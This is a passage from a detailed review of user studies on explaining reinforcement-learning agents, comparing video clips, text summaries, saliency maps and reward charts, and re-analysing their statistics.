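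The people who saw the largest difference made the best choices overall, and their advantage was greatest when the update had done harm. They chose correctly in 72.7% of those cases, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original room. The latter group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, accepting harmful updates more often than not even though they had been told that updates could make the agent worse. The clips they saw were still good evidence about the original room. When an update helped there, they recognised it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference.

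Satisfaction scores did not reflect this. They did not differ significantly, averaging 4.98 out of 7 for the original room, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random room. People who saw the original room were more likely to say that the clips helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

An important limitation of the experiment as evidence for clips over text is that Solomon and colleagues did not test a one-sentence message telling participants whether the update was an improvement. To find the room with the largest difference in score, the system had to know the scoring rule and run both versions, so it could also have calculated the average scores and written that message. Clips would have a clearer advantage where the system doesn't know exactly what its user wants and the user has to judge by watching, but the system would then need another way to choose the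 room.

### Adding reasons to the clips

Clips show what an agent does but not why. Two groups of researchers have tried to add the reasons without using a language model to generate them.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one with the game's normal rewards, one with rewards only for eating energy pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or randomly sampled ones, with or without saliency maps. They then described each agent's strategy, selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, and picked the better player from each pair of agents.

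The choice of clips mattered more than the saliency maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at selecting the objects and were more satisfied. Without maps, they were also significantly better at picking the stronger player. The maps made no significant difference on any task, although there were signs that they helped people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen. Most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers. One participant did not know whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or concentrate on a small area. Highlighting a ghost shows that it affected the agent's decision, but the viewer still has to work out whether the agent is trying to eat it or escape from it.

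Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried a more direct way of giving the reasons for an agent's actions. They trained agents to keep a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and to choose actions by the total. For example, a driving agent might give changing lanes a Q-value of 12, made up of 8 for the lane change itself, 3 for reaching the right-hand lane and 1 for speed. A bar chart of these values shows that the agent is changing lanes mostly because of the reward for the lane change itself. The chart comes from the calculation that produced the action, unlike a language model's explanation.

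The researchers tested the charts with 127 people on the driving task and 159 on Ms. Pac-Man. Each person saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS (HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in Ms. Pac-Man) or at random. The moments were shown as short videos without charts or as still images with charts. For each pair of rewards, participants judged whether the agent valued one more than the other or both equally. The charts significantly improved their answers in both tasks. Without charts, participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips answered significantly better than those who saw random clips in Ms. Pac-Man, but not in the driving task.

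People who saw only video did badly when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often each group correctly identified the agent's preference.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, video | 26% |
| Random moments, still images with charts | 44% |
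| HIGHLIGHTS moments, still images with charts | 55% |

With three possible answers, guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Both video groups scored below that, although the groups were small and the HIGHLIGHTS result is consistent with guessing.

The test was unusually easy for people who saw the charts, because the questions were about the same rewards that the bars displayed, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires developers to train the agent with separate rewards from the start, so it can't explain most existing agents. Still, the results weaken the argument that only text can give reasons. They also suggest that footage alone is a poor guide to what an agent values when it values several things nearly equally. People who saw the charts answered better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

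### How viewers fill in the gaps

A few clips can show only a tiny part of what an agent might do, so viewers have to generalise. Lage and colleagues studied two ways of doing this. Viewers can imitate, which means finding the most similar situation in the clips and assuming the agent will do the same thing again. They can also infer what goal the agent seems to have and work out how it would pursue that goal.

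Imitators and goal-inferrers need different examples. For imitators, the researchers chose individual moments that together would reduce prediction errors as much as possible, so that a new situation would usually resemble one in the summary. For goal-inferrers, they chose short sequences of consecutive steps, using a program that searches for the fewest sequences that together rule out as many wrong goals as possible. If an agent walks past a green square to reach a blue one, for example, the viewer can rule out every goal that would have made stopping at green the better choice.

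The researchers first tested the summaries on computer programs that generalised in one way or the other. The tasks were a grid of coloured squares with different rewards and a simulation of HIV treatment, in which the agent decides which of two drugs to give based on six measurements. The table shows how often each program correctly predicted the agent's action in situations outside the summary.

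| Task and program | Summary built for imitation | Summary built for goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid, imitating program | 63% | 24% |
| Coloured grid, goal-inferring program | 20% | 91% |
| HIV treatment, imitating program | 89% | 76% |
| HIV treatment, goal-inferring program | 44% | 91% |

Given a summary built for imitation, the goal-inferring program did no better in the grid than guessing, which would score 20%. The isolated moments in that summary gave it too little information about where the agent was heading. The imitating program also did poorly with the summary built for inferring goals, because a few paths across the grid leave many squares with no similar example. These figures exaggerate the typical mismatch, since the researchers picked summaries that showed the pattern. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), by Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, found that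 some summaries worked fairly well for both programs in the HIV task and in a small version of Pac-Man, but none did in the grid.

Lage and colleagues gave 147 participants one summary each of an agent's behavior and asked them to predict nine further actions. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of imitation and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants in that task predicted 45% of actions correctly with the summary built for imitation and 33% with the one built for goal inference. The difference was significant, and guessing would score 25%. So people predicted the agent's actions less accurately when the summary was designed for a way of reasoning that most of them did not use.

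In the grid, viewers averaged 38% with one kind of summary and 37% with the other. Their scores varied much more with how they approached the task. Those who described inferring a goal averaged 66%, while those who described imitating averaged 27%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The groups were small, with 20 and 11 people, and viewers chose their own approach, so those who inferred a goal may simply have been better at the task. Even so, the gap suggests that advice on how to watch the clips might help more than better clips would.

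Some people also used patterns that the designers had not anticipated. Several participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered. Others matched the shapes of the bar charts that showed the HIV measurements. Demonstrations avoid a language model's mistakes, but viewers can still misinterpret what they see, and researchers have to test them to find out.

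### Summaries for one viewer

*PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) includes a test in its summary of a robot's policy. It quizzes the viewer on what the robot will do, estimates what the viewer believes about the robot's policy, and chooses the next examples to correct any misunderstanding.

The system begins with a list of policies that the viewer might believe in. One task involves a rescue robot that puts out a fire, clears debris, delivers a first-aid kit and collects medicine, always in the same order. There are 24 possible orders, so the list contains 24 policies. The system then estimates how an example would change the viewer's belief in each:

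new belief = p × (belief if the viewer understood the example) + (1 − p) × old belief

The system uses the quiz answers to estimate p, the probability that the viewer understands an example. Suppose a viewer gives a 30% chance that the robot goes to the fire first and a 70% chance that it goes to the debris first. If she understood a clip of the robot passing the debris on its way to the fire, her belief in the correct order would rise to 100%. If p is 0.5, the system predicts a new belief of 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30% = 65%. A clip from a scene without debris would leave her belief at 30%, because she would expect the robot to go to the fire under either order. The system therefore shows her the scene with the debris.

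The researchers tested the system in person on 30 students, who first learned one policy for the robot and then heard that a software update might have changed its behaviour. All the students took the quizzes, but the system used the answers to choose examples for only 15 of them. The other 15 saw examples that did not depend on their answers. Afterwards, the students had to put the robot's goals in order and remove false ones from the list. In the rescue task, the average score was 88% with personalised examples and 77% without. In a task where the robot had to find the right door, the averages were 86% and 71%. Both differences were significant. The personalised group also scored higher when predicting single actions, but the researchers did not report a significant difference for that measure.

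The method depends on a list of possible policies, which was easy to write for a robot with four jobs. With a more complicated agent, a viewer may believe something that nobody thought to include. In a preliminary study with 33 people, the system identified the policy participants had learned about in only 12 cases in the rescue task and two in the door task, though it often chose a very similar one.

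The preliminary study is also the closest Qian and colleagues came to testing text. Participants read a sentence about the robot's goal, such as that it would go to the closest door but avoid door 4, and then predicted its actions. They got about 6 of 12 right in the door task and 9 of 12 in the rescue task. The researchers conclude that a written description of the goal is not enough and that people need demonstrations. But no group in that study saw clips instead, so the scores are not evidence that clips would have worked better. The sentence also left out rules that affect single actions, such as that the robot moves forward before turning when it needs to do both, and a longer text could have included them.

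## The case for judging explanations by performance

In several of the experiments on clips, one summary helped people much more than another, but people liked the two about equally. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should expect this. A rating records what people think of an explanation, but an explanation should help people do something, such as find a fault in an agent or work with it. Researchers should therefore give people a task and measure how well they do it.

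Gyevnar and Towers want to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability "to affect or change human behaviour". In practice they mean a change for the better, because the tests they propose have right answers or scores. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, since it also covers the clips that steered Amir and Amir's participants towards the weakest Ms. Pac-Man agent.

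They also complain that ratings may shift with the wording of a question and with who answers it, which makes results hard to reproduce. They add that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it well, without testing it on its intended users or for its intended purpose. A developer hunting for a bug needs different information from a passenger deciding whether to trust a self-driving car, and a high average rating for clarity doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives either of them what they need.

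### What each test can show

Action prediction is the easiest test to set up, since the researcher only has to run the agent and note its next move. In harder versions, people predict several moves in a row or name the move the agent rates worst. Gyevnar and Towers mainly object that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone could predict many of them without understanding what they are for. The test also forces researchers to leave out some useful explanations, such as those that name the agent's next move, because people who read them would score almost perfectly.

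Results can also be hard to interpret when the scoring rewards caution as well as knowledge. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched ten-second clips of the war game StarCraft II and chose between three descriptions of the agent's next action, or answered "I don't know". A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" one and a wrong answer none, for a maximum of 16 over eight questions. This discourages guessing, since someone who guessed every time would average 5.3, while someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) gives the score with the best explanation as 11. That could mean five or six correct answers, or three correct answers and five "I don't know" answers.

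Goal identification tests understanding of the whole policy. Nobody can pass it just by noticing that an agent usually moves forward. It requires a separately trained agent for every goal, and the goals have to produce different behaviour. Towers criticises earlier studies for using overlapping goals, because two agents may then behave the same way for part of the game. The explanation also must not mention the goal, which would be a problem for SySLLM because its prompt includes the agent's goal. If a summary began by saying that the agent was trying to open the door, readers could get full marks without learning anything from the rest.

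An agent's sub-goals, such as fetching the key, fall between its next move and its final goal. Knowing the next move or the final goal is not enough to determine the next sub-goal, so asking participants to predict it lets researchers test a wider range of explanations. But an agent keeps no list of its sub-goals, so a researcher may have to infer them from its behavior. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a similar test in a strategy game where the agent's later purchases reveal its plan. Participants saw the two sides' buildings and workers, learned that the enemy was building heavy units, and chose the agent's plan from eight options, such as building a barracks and then ranged units. Random guessing would be right one time in eight, though people who know such games could do better by considering what they would build themselves. The comparison was demanding for the explanation, a model of causes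 and effects in the game, because only participants without it could look back at earlier moments of play.

In a counterfactual test, people say what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. Suppose the key-and-door agent is about to open the door, and the options include taking away its key and moving a wall on the far side of the room. Researchers can check each answer by making the change and running the agent. But anyone who knows how locks work would choose the key without reading an explanation, so the wrong options need to be plausible. The test is useless for judging counterfactual explanations, because those explanations contain the answer.

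*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested an explanation of that sort, so it used other questions. Researchers showed people five moments from each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One group saw only these moments, while another also saw an altered version of each screen, intended to make the agent move elsewhere. Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent. Those without the altered screens averaged 0.8 points out of 3, and those with them averaged 1.65, although they were no more satisfied. The improvement is surprising, because only 46% to 59% of altered screens had the intended effect when the researchers fed them back to the agents. It may also be exaggerated, because the researchers removed people who never looked at the altered screens, a check that could not remove careless people from the other group. This left 23 participants with altered screens and 30 without.

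Participants then had to choose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive longest. The altered screens gave no significant advantage in this task. The researchers think this is because the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can outscore it by eating blue ghosts. An explanation can therefore pass one objective test and fail another, so anyone who judges explanations by performance has to decide which tests matter.

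### Why ratings still matter

Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings. People may refuse to use an explanation they find confusing or tedious, even if they would do well with it. A developer who can choose between a chart and a video will probably open the one she likes, and a test that makes participants use the chart cannot show whether she would ignore it.

The effort an explanation requires also matters. Researchers can measure it by asking people how hard they had to think or by timing them. Towers describes a small experiment in which the two methods agreed. Fifteen people predicted a program's output from a decision tree, a list of rules or a simplified neural network. They took 2.3 seconds with the tree, 2.1 with the list and 7.8 with the network, and rated the network as much the hardest to interpret. But Gyevnar and Towers warn that time is a very noisy measure. People may answer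 quickly because the explanation is clear or because they have stopped trying.

Self-reports are also the simplest way to find out whether people know when they are wrong. Gyevnar and Towers want people's beliefs about an explanation to match its performance, because somebody with a firm but mistaken idea of an agent may be worse off than somebody with no explanation. Checking this requires both self-reports and performance measures. The user study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) collected both from 70 people. Participants had to find what in an agent's surroundings had caused it to fail, and the researchers also measured their satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

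### Four Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues put the argument into practice with their goal identification study. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents that differed in what earned them reward:

- The dot-eater got 1 point per dot, or a point every two or three steps.
- The ghost-hunter got 1 point for each energy pill and each ghost eaten, or a point every 20 to 30 steps. (Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and only blue ghosts are edible.)
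- The survivor got half a point for every step it stayed alive.
- The life-loser lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. In each question they saw a screen from the game and an explanation of what one agent would do there. They chose that agent's goal from the four and reported how confident they were. The explanations were these:

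- **A video of similar behaviour.** A program searched recordings of the agent's past play for the screen most like the current one and showed what the agent had done next.
- **Reward text with a chart.** The researchers used agents that predict the reward for each of the next 40 steps separately. A bar chart displayed the predictions, and the language model GPT-4o described the pattern in a sentence.
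- **Next-action text.** A sentence named the move the agent would make, such as moving right.
- **A saliency map.** Colours highlighted what mattered to the agent's next move, as in the maps that Huber and colleagues tested.

Towers had developed the video and the reward text, and included the other two as baselines.

The study had no group without an explanation, but its design largely made up for that. The researchers took 20 screens, five from each agent's play, and generated explanations of what all four agents would do on each one, so each goal was the right answer equally often for every screen. Someone who ignored the explanations and judged only by the screen would have averaged 25%, however well they knew the game.

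Participants chose the right goal 53.0% of the time with the video, 34.9% with the reward text, 28.7% with the next-action text and 22.5% with the saliency map. The gap was wider in the number of people who got at least three of the four questions right, which was 44 with the video and between five and nine with each of the other explanations. About five people would have done so by guessing. No participant got more than 9 of the 16 questions right.

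### What gave the goals away

The overall figures hide large differences between the agents. The table shows the number of correct answers for each one, out of about 100.

| Explanation | Dot-eater | Ghost-hunter | Survivor | Life-loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward text and chart | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next-action text | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

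The reward text came second almost entirely because of the life-loser. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so a reader who saw a forecast of losses could identify it without understanding anything else. To tell the other three apart, readers had to notice how often rewards came and connect that with the goals, which most could not do. They mistook the survivor for the dot-eater 42 times and recognised it 27 times, perhaps because a steady stream of small rewards sounds like eating dots. Without the life-loser, accuracy with the reward text would have been about 30%.

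People can also score highly on one agent because they choose its goal often. With the next-action text, people recognised the survivor 46 times, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so only 32% of those choices were right. With the reward text, they chose "lose a life" only 75 times and were right 68% of the time, so they had learned something real, though simple. The video's best result should be discounted for a similar reason, since people chose the ghost-hunter's goal 153 times and were right less than half the time.

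The mistakes people made with the video are easy to understand. The life-loser runs at ghosts, as the ghost-hunter does after eating an energy pill. When the ghosts are blue, it keeps away from them because touching one would not kill it, and this can look like an attempt to survive. People mistook the life-loser for the ghost-hunter 28 times and for the survivor 21 times. They also gave the dot-eater the ghost-hunter's goal slightly more often than its own. One participant asked about the agent in a video, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?"

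The next-action text often could not have revealed the goal. Towers found that on nine of the 20 screens, different agents had the same best move, so the same sentence was correct for more than one goal. Some sentences also named a move into a wall. People who spent longer on this text were right more often, probably because they imagined how each goal would lead to the move. There was no similar link between time and accuracy for the other explanations.

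Towers and colleagues think the saliency map misled people, because the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. They suggest that the agents' networks rely on different parts of the screen than a human player would look at. But some of the margins between answers were tiny, such as 30 to 27. A chi-squared test on the published counts shows no significant link between the agents' real goals and the answers people gave with the map (p is about 0.2) or with the next-action text. The simplest reading is that neither explanation told people much about the goal.

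The saliency map failed here, but such maps can help with other tasks. Towers describes an experiment in which 40 good chess players solved puzzles. With maps made by the same method, they solved 72% and took 67 seconds on average. Without a map they solved 57% and took 78 seconds, and with a rival kind of map only 25%. Highlighting the important pieces may be enough for an expert looking for a move, but a newcomer trying to work out an agent's goal has to know why something is important. One participant in the Ms. Pac-Man study could not tell whether the colours marked places to escape to or things the agent wanted.

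### Confident and wrong

People said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and only 38% of those answers were right. The table shows accuracy at each confidence level, with the number of correct answers out of the total in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 80% (4 of 5) | 31% (10 of 32) | 49% (45 of 92) | 56% (119 of 213) | 60% (35 of 58) |
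| Reward text and chart | 56% (9 of 16) | 31% (22 of 72) | 33% (43 of 132) | 37% (55 of 149) | 35% (11 of 31) |
| Next-action text | 56% (5 of 9) | 29% (12 of 42) | 29% (37 of 129) | 30% (51 of 172) | 21% (10 of 48) |
| Saliency map | 21% (3 of 14) | 17% (14 of 83) | 25% (29 of 115) | 24% (34 of 143) | 24% (11 of 45) |

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy with the video, apart from five odd answers, but not with the next-action text, where people who were very confident were right only 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues go further and say that accuracy with this text fell as confidence rose, but the numbers are too small to support that. The 20.8% represents ten correct answers out of 48, when guessing would have produced twelve, and accuracy hardly changed across the three middle levels of confidence. The results do show that very confident people did no better than guessing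 and didn't know it.

One participant's comment on the next-action text may explain why. The participant found the task easier "as I knew the intentions", although the text gave only the agent's next move, not its intentions. A plain sentence about what an agent will do next is easy to understand, and people may mistake that for understanding the agent.

A person's average confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.159, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The time people spent was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues dismiss this as weak, but among 100 people a correlation that high would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. Most people took between three and six minutes on the questions, and almost everyone who spent more than eight scored above 35%. Some of the faster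 participants may have been clicking through without much thought.

After each set of four questions, participants rated the explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease of identifying goals | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward text and chart | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
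| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

A researcher who had collected only these ratings would have correctly identified the best explanation. In an earlier survey by Towers, people preferred his video explanations to saliency maps 83.3% of the time, and the goal test supported that preference for one of those videos. But the researcher would also have concluded that the next-action text was nearly as good as the video, since they scored 3.50 and 3.56 for understanding, when their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. She would have rejected the reward text too, because it came last on every rating scale, although it came second in the test.

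People were no better at judging how well they had understood the reward text. The 19 who said they had understood very little of it were right 42% of the time, and the 34 who said they had mostly understood it were right 31% of the time. The groups are small enough that the difference could be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that people can report their own understanding. Perhaps the chart made it easy to identify the agent that lost lives, even for people who found the rest confusing.

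This fits the argument of Gyevnar and Towers, but Towers and colleagues' claim that self-reports "cannot determine effectiveness" is broader than the evidence supports. The study compares only four explanations, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. People who can see their mistakes might judge better which explanations help them.

### Did video beat text?

A video ranked first in the study, and a sentence describing the agent's next action scored close to chance. But these explanations differed in content as well as format, since the video showed a stretch of behaviour and the sentence covered a single move. The top two explanations, the video and one made up mostly of words and bars, both showed more of the agent's future than the others. The results are therefore equally good evidence that demonstrations work better than text and that people need to know about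 the agent's future to identify its goal.

The next-action text was also a poor example of what text can do. Gyevnar and Towers had suggested that a sentence naming the next action could serve as a no-explanation baseline, and it performed roughly like one. A fairer comparison would have used a sentence describing the video, such as one saying that the agent ate an energy pill and chased two blue ghosts. No participant saw a sentence like that. It might have done as well as the video, or better, because it would have picked out the part that mattered. However, writing it would have required judgement. "Moved left four times, then up" describes the same clip but would have helped far less, while "hunted the ghosts" would have nearly stated the answer.

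The people in the study also didn't see any policy summaries. Each explanation covered one moment of play, and people had to work out the whole goal from that. A SySLLM summary covers dozens of episodes and a HIGHLIGHTS summary covers several important moments, so either could perform quite differently. Asking people to match summaries to agents, as Admoni and colleagues did, is a more direct test of both.

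Septon and colleagues found that bar charts helped people more than videos did, which is a reason to doubt that video has a general advantage. Their charts showed the rewards an agent expected, with a separate bar for each source of reward, such as energy pills or ghosts. The charts in Towers and colleagues' goal identification study showed when expected rewards would come but not their source, which people had to infer. Changing what a chart shows can apparently matter more than replacing it with a video.

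If Towers and colleagues ran the survey again, they would add attention checks and make three other changes. They would describe the task and the explanations more clearly, because one or the other confused several people, and Towers suggests a pilot study for this. The unclear descriptions probably hurt the reward text most, as one participant "hadn't got a clue how to read the charts". The team would also ask more questions about each explanation and train the agents for longer. The agents sometimes made moves that did not serve their goals, and people watching the video could not tell whether such a move was a mistake or deliberate.

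Towers adds that people may treat a video game playfully and might examine an explanation more carefully if an agent's mistakes could hurt someone. His thesis also lists whether visual explanations are better than text as an open question in research on explaining agents.

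## Can people pick out the right agent from a summary?

In the second part of their experiment, after the preference task, Admoni and colleagues gave people either SySLLM text summaries or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and asked which of three agents each summary described.

Participants answered one question about each of the three key-and-door agents, first the goal-directed one, then the random one, then the short-sighted one. Each question included three short videos. One showed the agent from the summary, and the other two showed distractors, which the paper does not identify. Participants chose a video, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and explained their choice in writing. Each participant had the same kind of summary, either text or clips, for all three questions.

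### The scores

Both groups did better than chance (one in three) on every question, and the difference between them was never significant. Admoni and colleagues plot the success rates in a bar chart and give an odds ratio and a chi-square value for each agent. The chi-square value measures how far the results depart from what would be expected if text and clips worked equally well.

These statistics are precise enough to recover the number of correct answers. Suppose that on the first question 78 of 93 people in one group were right, and 89 of 99 in the other. The odds of a correct answer are then 78 to 15, or 5.2, in the first group and 89 to 10, or 8.9, in the second. Dividing 5.2 by 8.9 gives 0.5843, the published odds ratio. The chi-square value matches too:

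192 × (|78 × 10 − 15 × 89| − 96)² / (93 × 99 × 167 × 25) = 1.0523

Here 192 is the number of participants, of whom 167 were right and 25 were wrong. Subtracting 96, half the number of participants, is a "continuity correction", which makes the test slightly more cautious. Some statistical software applies it automatically. With the same two group sizes, the counts in the table also reproduce the published statistics for the other two agents to the last digit, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

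| Agent | Correct with text | Correct with clips | Text minus clips | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 78 of 93 (84%) | 89 of 99 (90%) | −6 points | −16 to +4 |
| Random | 49 of 93 (53%) | 59 of 99 (60%) | −7 points | −21 to +7 |
| Short-sighted | 70 of 93 (75%) | 68 of 99 (69%) | +7 points | −6 to +19 |

The scores in the table are based on reading the published odds ratios (0.58, 0.76 and 1.39) as the odds for text divided by the odds for clips. The paper doesn't state the direction, but in its comparison of confidence a positive difference means more confidence with text, so the ratios probably put text first too. If they don't, the two groups' scores swap and text comes out ahead of clips for the goal-directed and random agents, still without a significant difference.

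About four in ten people chose the wrong video for the random agent, which is surprising because an agent that picks its actions blindly should be easy to tell from one that heads for a door. Its text summary mentions that it repeatedly opens and closes doors and picks up keys only to drop them. These are good clues, but a random agent has to come across a door or a key by chance before it can do either, and a 20-second video may show neither. The distractors may also have looked aimless, since the short-sighted agent is slow and sometimes fails.

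### Why a tie is hard to prove

The differences weren't significant, which means that chance alone could easily have produced gaps as large as those in the table, but the true gaps may not be zero. The 95% intervals give a better idea of what the experiment can rule out. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For the random agent, the results are compatible with anything from clips being 21 points better to text being 7 points better.

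The intervals look equally wide as odds ratios. They run from 0.25 to 1.38 for the goal-directed agent, from 0.43 to 1.34 for the random one and from 0.74 to 2.62 for the short-sighted one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.25 would mean that the odds of a correct answer with text were only a quarter of those with clips. (A reader who assumed that the published chi-square values had no continuity correction would get slightly wider intervals: about 0.21 to 1.63, 0.39 to 1.48 and 0.65 to 2.94.)

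The groups were too small to detect moderate differences. With about 96 people in each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 17 percentage points. Depending on how hard the question was, this threshold was about 14 points for the goal-directed agent, 18 for the short-sighted one and 20 for the random one. If clips were really 10 points better for the random agent, a study of this size would miss the difference more than two times in three.

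Admoni and colleagues nevertheless write that people who used text performed "equally well or better" at identifying policies. "Better" has little support because, if the table labels the groups correctly, text scored higher for only one of the three agents, by a margin that chance could explain. To support "equally well", researchers would normally decide in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. None of the three intervals would fit within a limit of 10 points either way.

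Across all three questions, people with text got 197 of 279 answers right (71%) and people with clips got 216 of 297 (73%). The interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of clips to 5 in favour of text. It would be somewhat wider if people who got one question right also tended to get the others right, which can't be determined from the published statistics. A large overall advantage for either medium is therefore unlikely in this test, but text could still be slightly better or moderately worse.

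Averaging could also hide real differences between agents. Text might help people recognise an agent with an easily described habit, such as following the right-hand wall, while clips might help more when an agent's behaviour is hard to describe. The scores fit that pattern, but the change from 6 points behind to 7 points ahead is small enough to be due to chance.

### More confident, perhaps more accurate

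In the identification task, the two groups differed significantly only in confidence. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident in their answers than people who watched the clips (p = 0.0008). The difference was about half a standard deviation and would remain significant after correcting for having tested three agents. For the other two agents, confidence was almost the same in both groups.

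The text may have made people confident because it gave them a specific habit to look for, while people with clips had to work one out themselves. Participants' written explanations of their choices could show whether readers looked for the wall-following, but the paper quotes comments only from the preference task.

Admoni and colleagues treat the text group's higher confidence as a sign that text offers "stronger interpretive cues", but the group's accuracy does not clearly support this. It was right 7 percentage points more often, and the true difference could be anywhere from 19 points in its favour to 6 points against it. The extra confidence may have been justified, or readers may simply have found a plain rule reassuring. Towers and colleagues found only a weak link between people's confidence and their accuracy, which is a reason not to count confidence as evidence of understanding.

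A good explanation should make people more confident when they choose correctly, but not when they choose wrongly. The paper reports only average confidence, which doesn't separate the two cases. The researchers could have used the answers they already had to compare, for each medium, the confidence of people who chose correctly with that of people who chose wrongly.

### What participants already knew

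Participants had just finished the preference task, where each had studied one of these agents through both text and clips. About half had studied the goal-directed agent and half the short-sighted one. When the same agent came up in the identification task, they could rely on memory. A person in the clips group who remembered reading about the right-wall method could use it to find the short-sighted agent, even though her summary for this task contained no words.

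This would tend to make the two groups' scores more alike, and it also makes the scores hard to interpret. If everyone who had already studied the goal-directed agent recognised it, the others would have needed to score only 68% with text and 80% with clips to produce the averages in the table. Admoni and colleagues assigned each participant to one agent in the preference task, so they could separate those who had studied the goal-directed agent from those who had not, but the paper gives no such breakdown.

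No participant had studied the random agent beforehand, which may be another reason people found it hardest. It also makes the question about that agent the fairest comparison of the three. The clips group scored 7 points higher on this question. This is only weak evidence for clips, since the interval includes a 7-point advantage for text, but it makes it harder to argue that text would have done better if participants had had no prior study.

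The order of the summaries is a smaller problem. Everyone who used text in the identification task had seen the text first in the preference task, and everyone who used clips had seen the clips first. Varying the order was a sensible precaution in the preference task, but it meant that the identification groups differed in more than their medium. The text group had just watched clips when the identification task began, while the clips group had just read a text summary. If the researchers had randomly assigned participants again before the identification task, about half of each group would have had each order.

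### An easier job for clips?

The answers to every question were videos, which may have favoured people who had been shown clips. They could look for a video that resembled their clips, such as one where the agent turned on the spot in the same way or hesitated at the same sort of corner, without knowing what the agent was trying to do. People given text had to picture the described behaviour before they could compare it with a video. The text group might have had the advantage if the researchers had shown people a video and asked them to choose among three written descriptions.

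The best argument that the results favour text is that readers scored about as well as viewers on average, despite having to make this extra step. Nobody ran the reverse task, so it is unknown how much the step lowered their scores.

Text also had an advantage because the three agents differed greatly in skill. A reader who learned only that the agent was efficient, or that it had no clear strategy, could choose the most or least capable agent in the videos and ignore the rest of the summary. The researchers could have tested how much the details added by giving a third group one-word descriptions, such as "skilled" or "aimless".

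Such cues could also mislead readers. According to its summary, the short-sighted agent identifies keys and doors "efficiently" and uses them correctly, but that description would fit the goal-directed agent equally well. The goal-directed agent's behaviour, according to its own summary, may involve "a level of exploration or randomness". A reader who gave that phrase too much weight might have chosen a more erratic agent. These phrases may have led to some wrong answers, and the language model might not have included them if it had generated the summaries again.

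HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chooses moments for the clips by comparing the Q-values of an agent's actions, but the researchers trained their agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns how likely the agent should be to take each action and how good each state is. It doesn't produce a separate Q-value for every action, and the random agent had no training at all. So the researchers must have scored the moments in some other way, which the paper doesn't describe. This may hardly matter for the random agent. It almost never earns a reward whatever it does next, so nearly all its moments are equally unimportant by the HIGHLIGHTS formula, and the choice of clips may have been close to arbitrary. If the table has the groups the right way round, people still identified the random agent at least as often from clips as from text, probably because almost any clip of it looks random.

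Participants saw only one summary per agent from each method, as in the Ms. Pac-Man test of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, so the results are weak evidence about how the two methods compare in general.

### What a correct match shows

A participant who matched a summary to its agent had learned enough to distinguish that agent from two others. If one obvious feature set the agent apart, the participant may have noticed nothing else about it. Choosing between three agents that all follow walls but react differently to a locked door would have required more exact knowledge.

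A correct match also doesn't show that someone can predict what the agent will do in a new situation. A reader may identify the short-sighted agent because it runs along walls, but still not know whether it will continue along the wall or retrace its steps when it is holding the key and the door is outside its field of view. To predict that, she would need to know how the agent chooses its actions in that state.

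A 20-second video is also unlikely to show one of the goal-directed agent's occasional failures to open the door, so a summary that explained when and why the agent fails would do no better in this test than one that left the failures out. Yet that explanation may be the most useful thing a summary can give someone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

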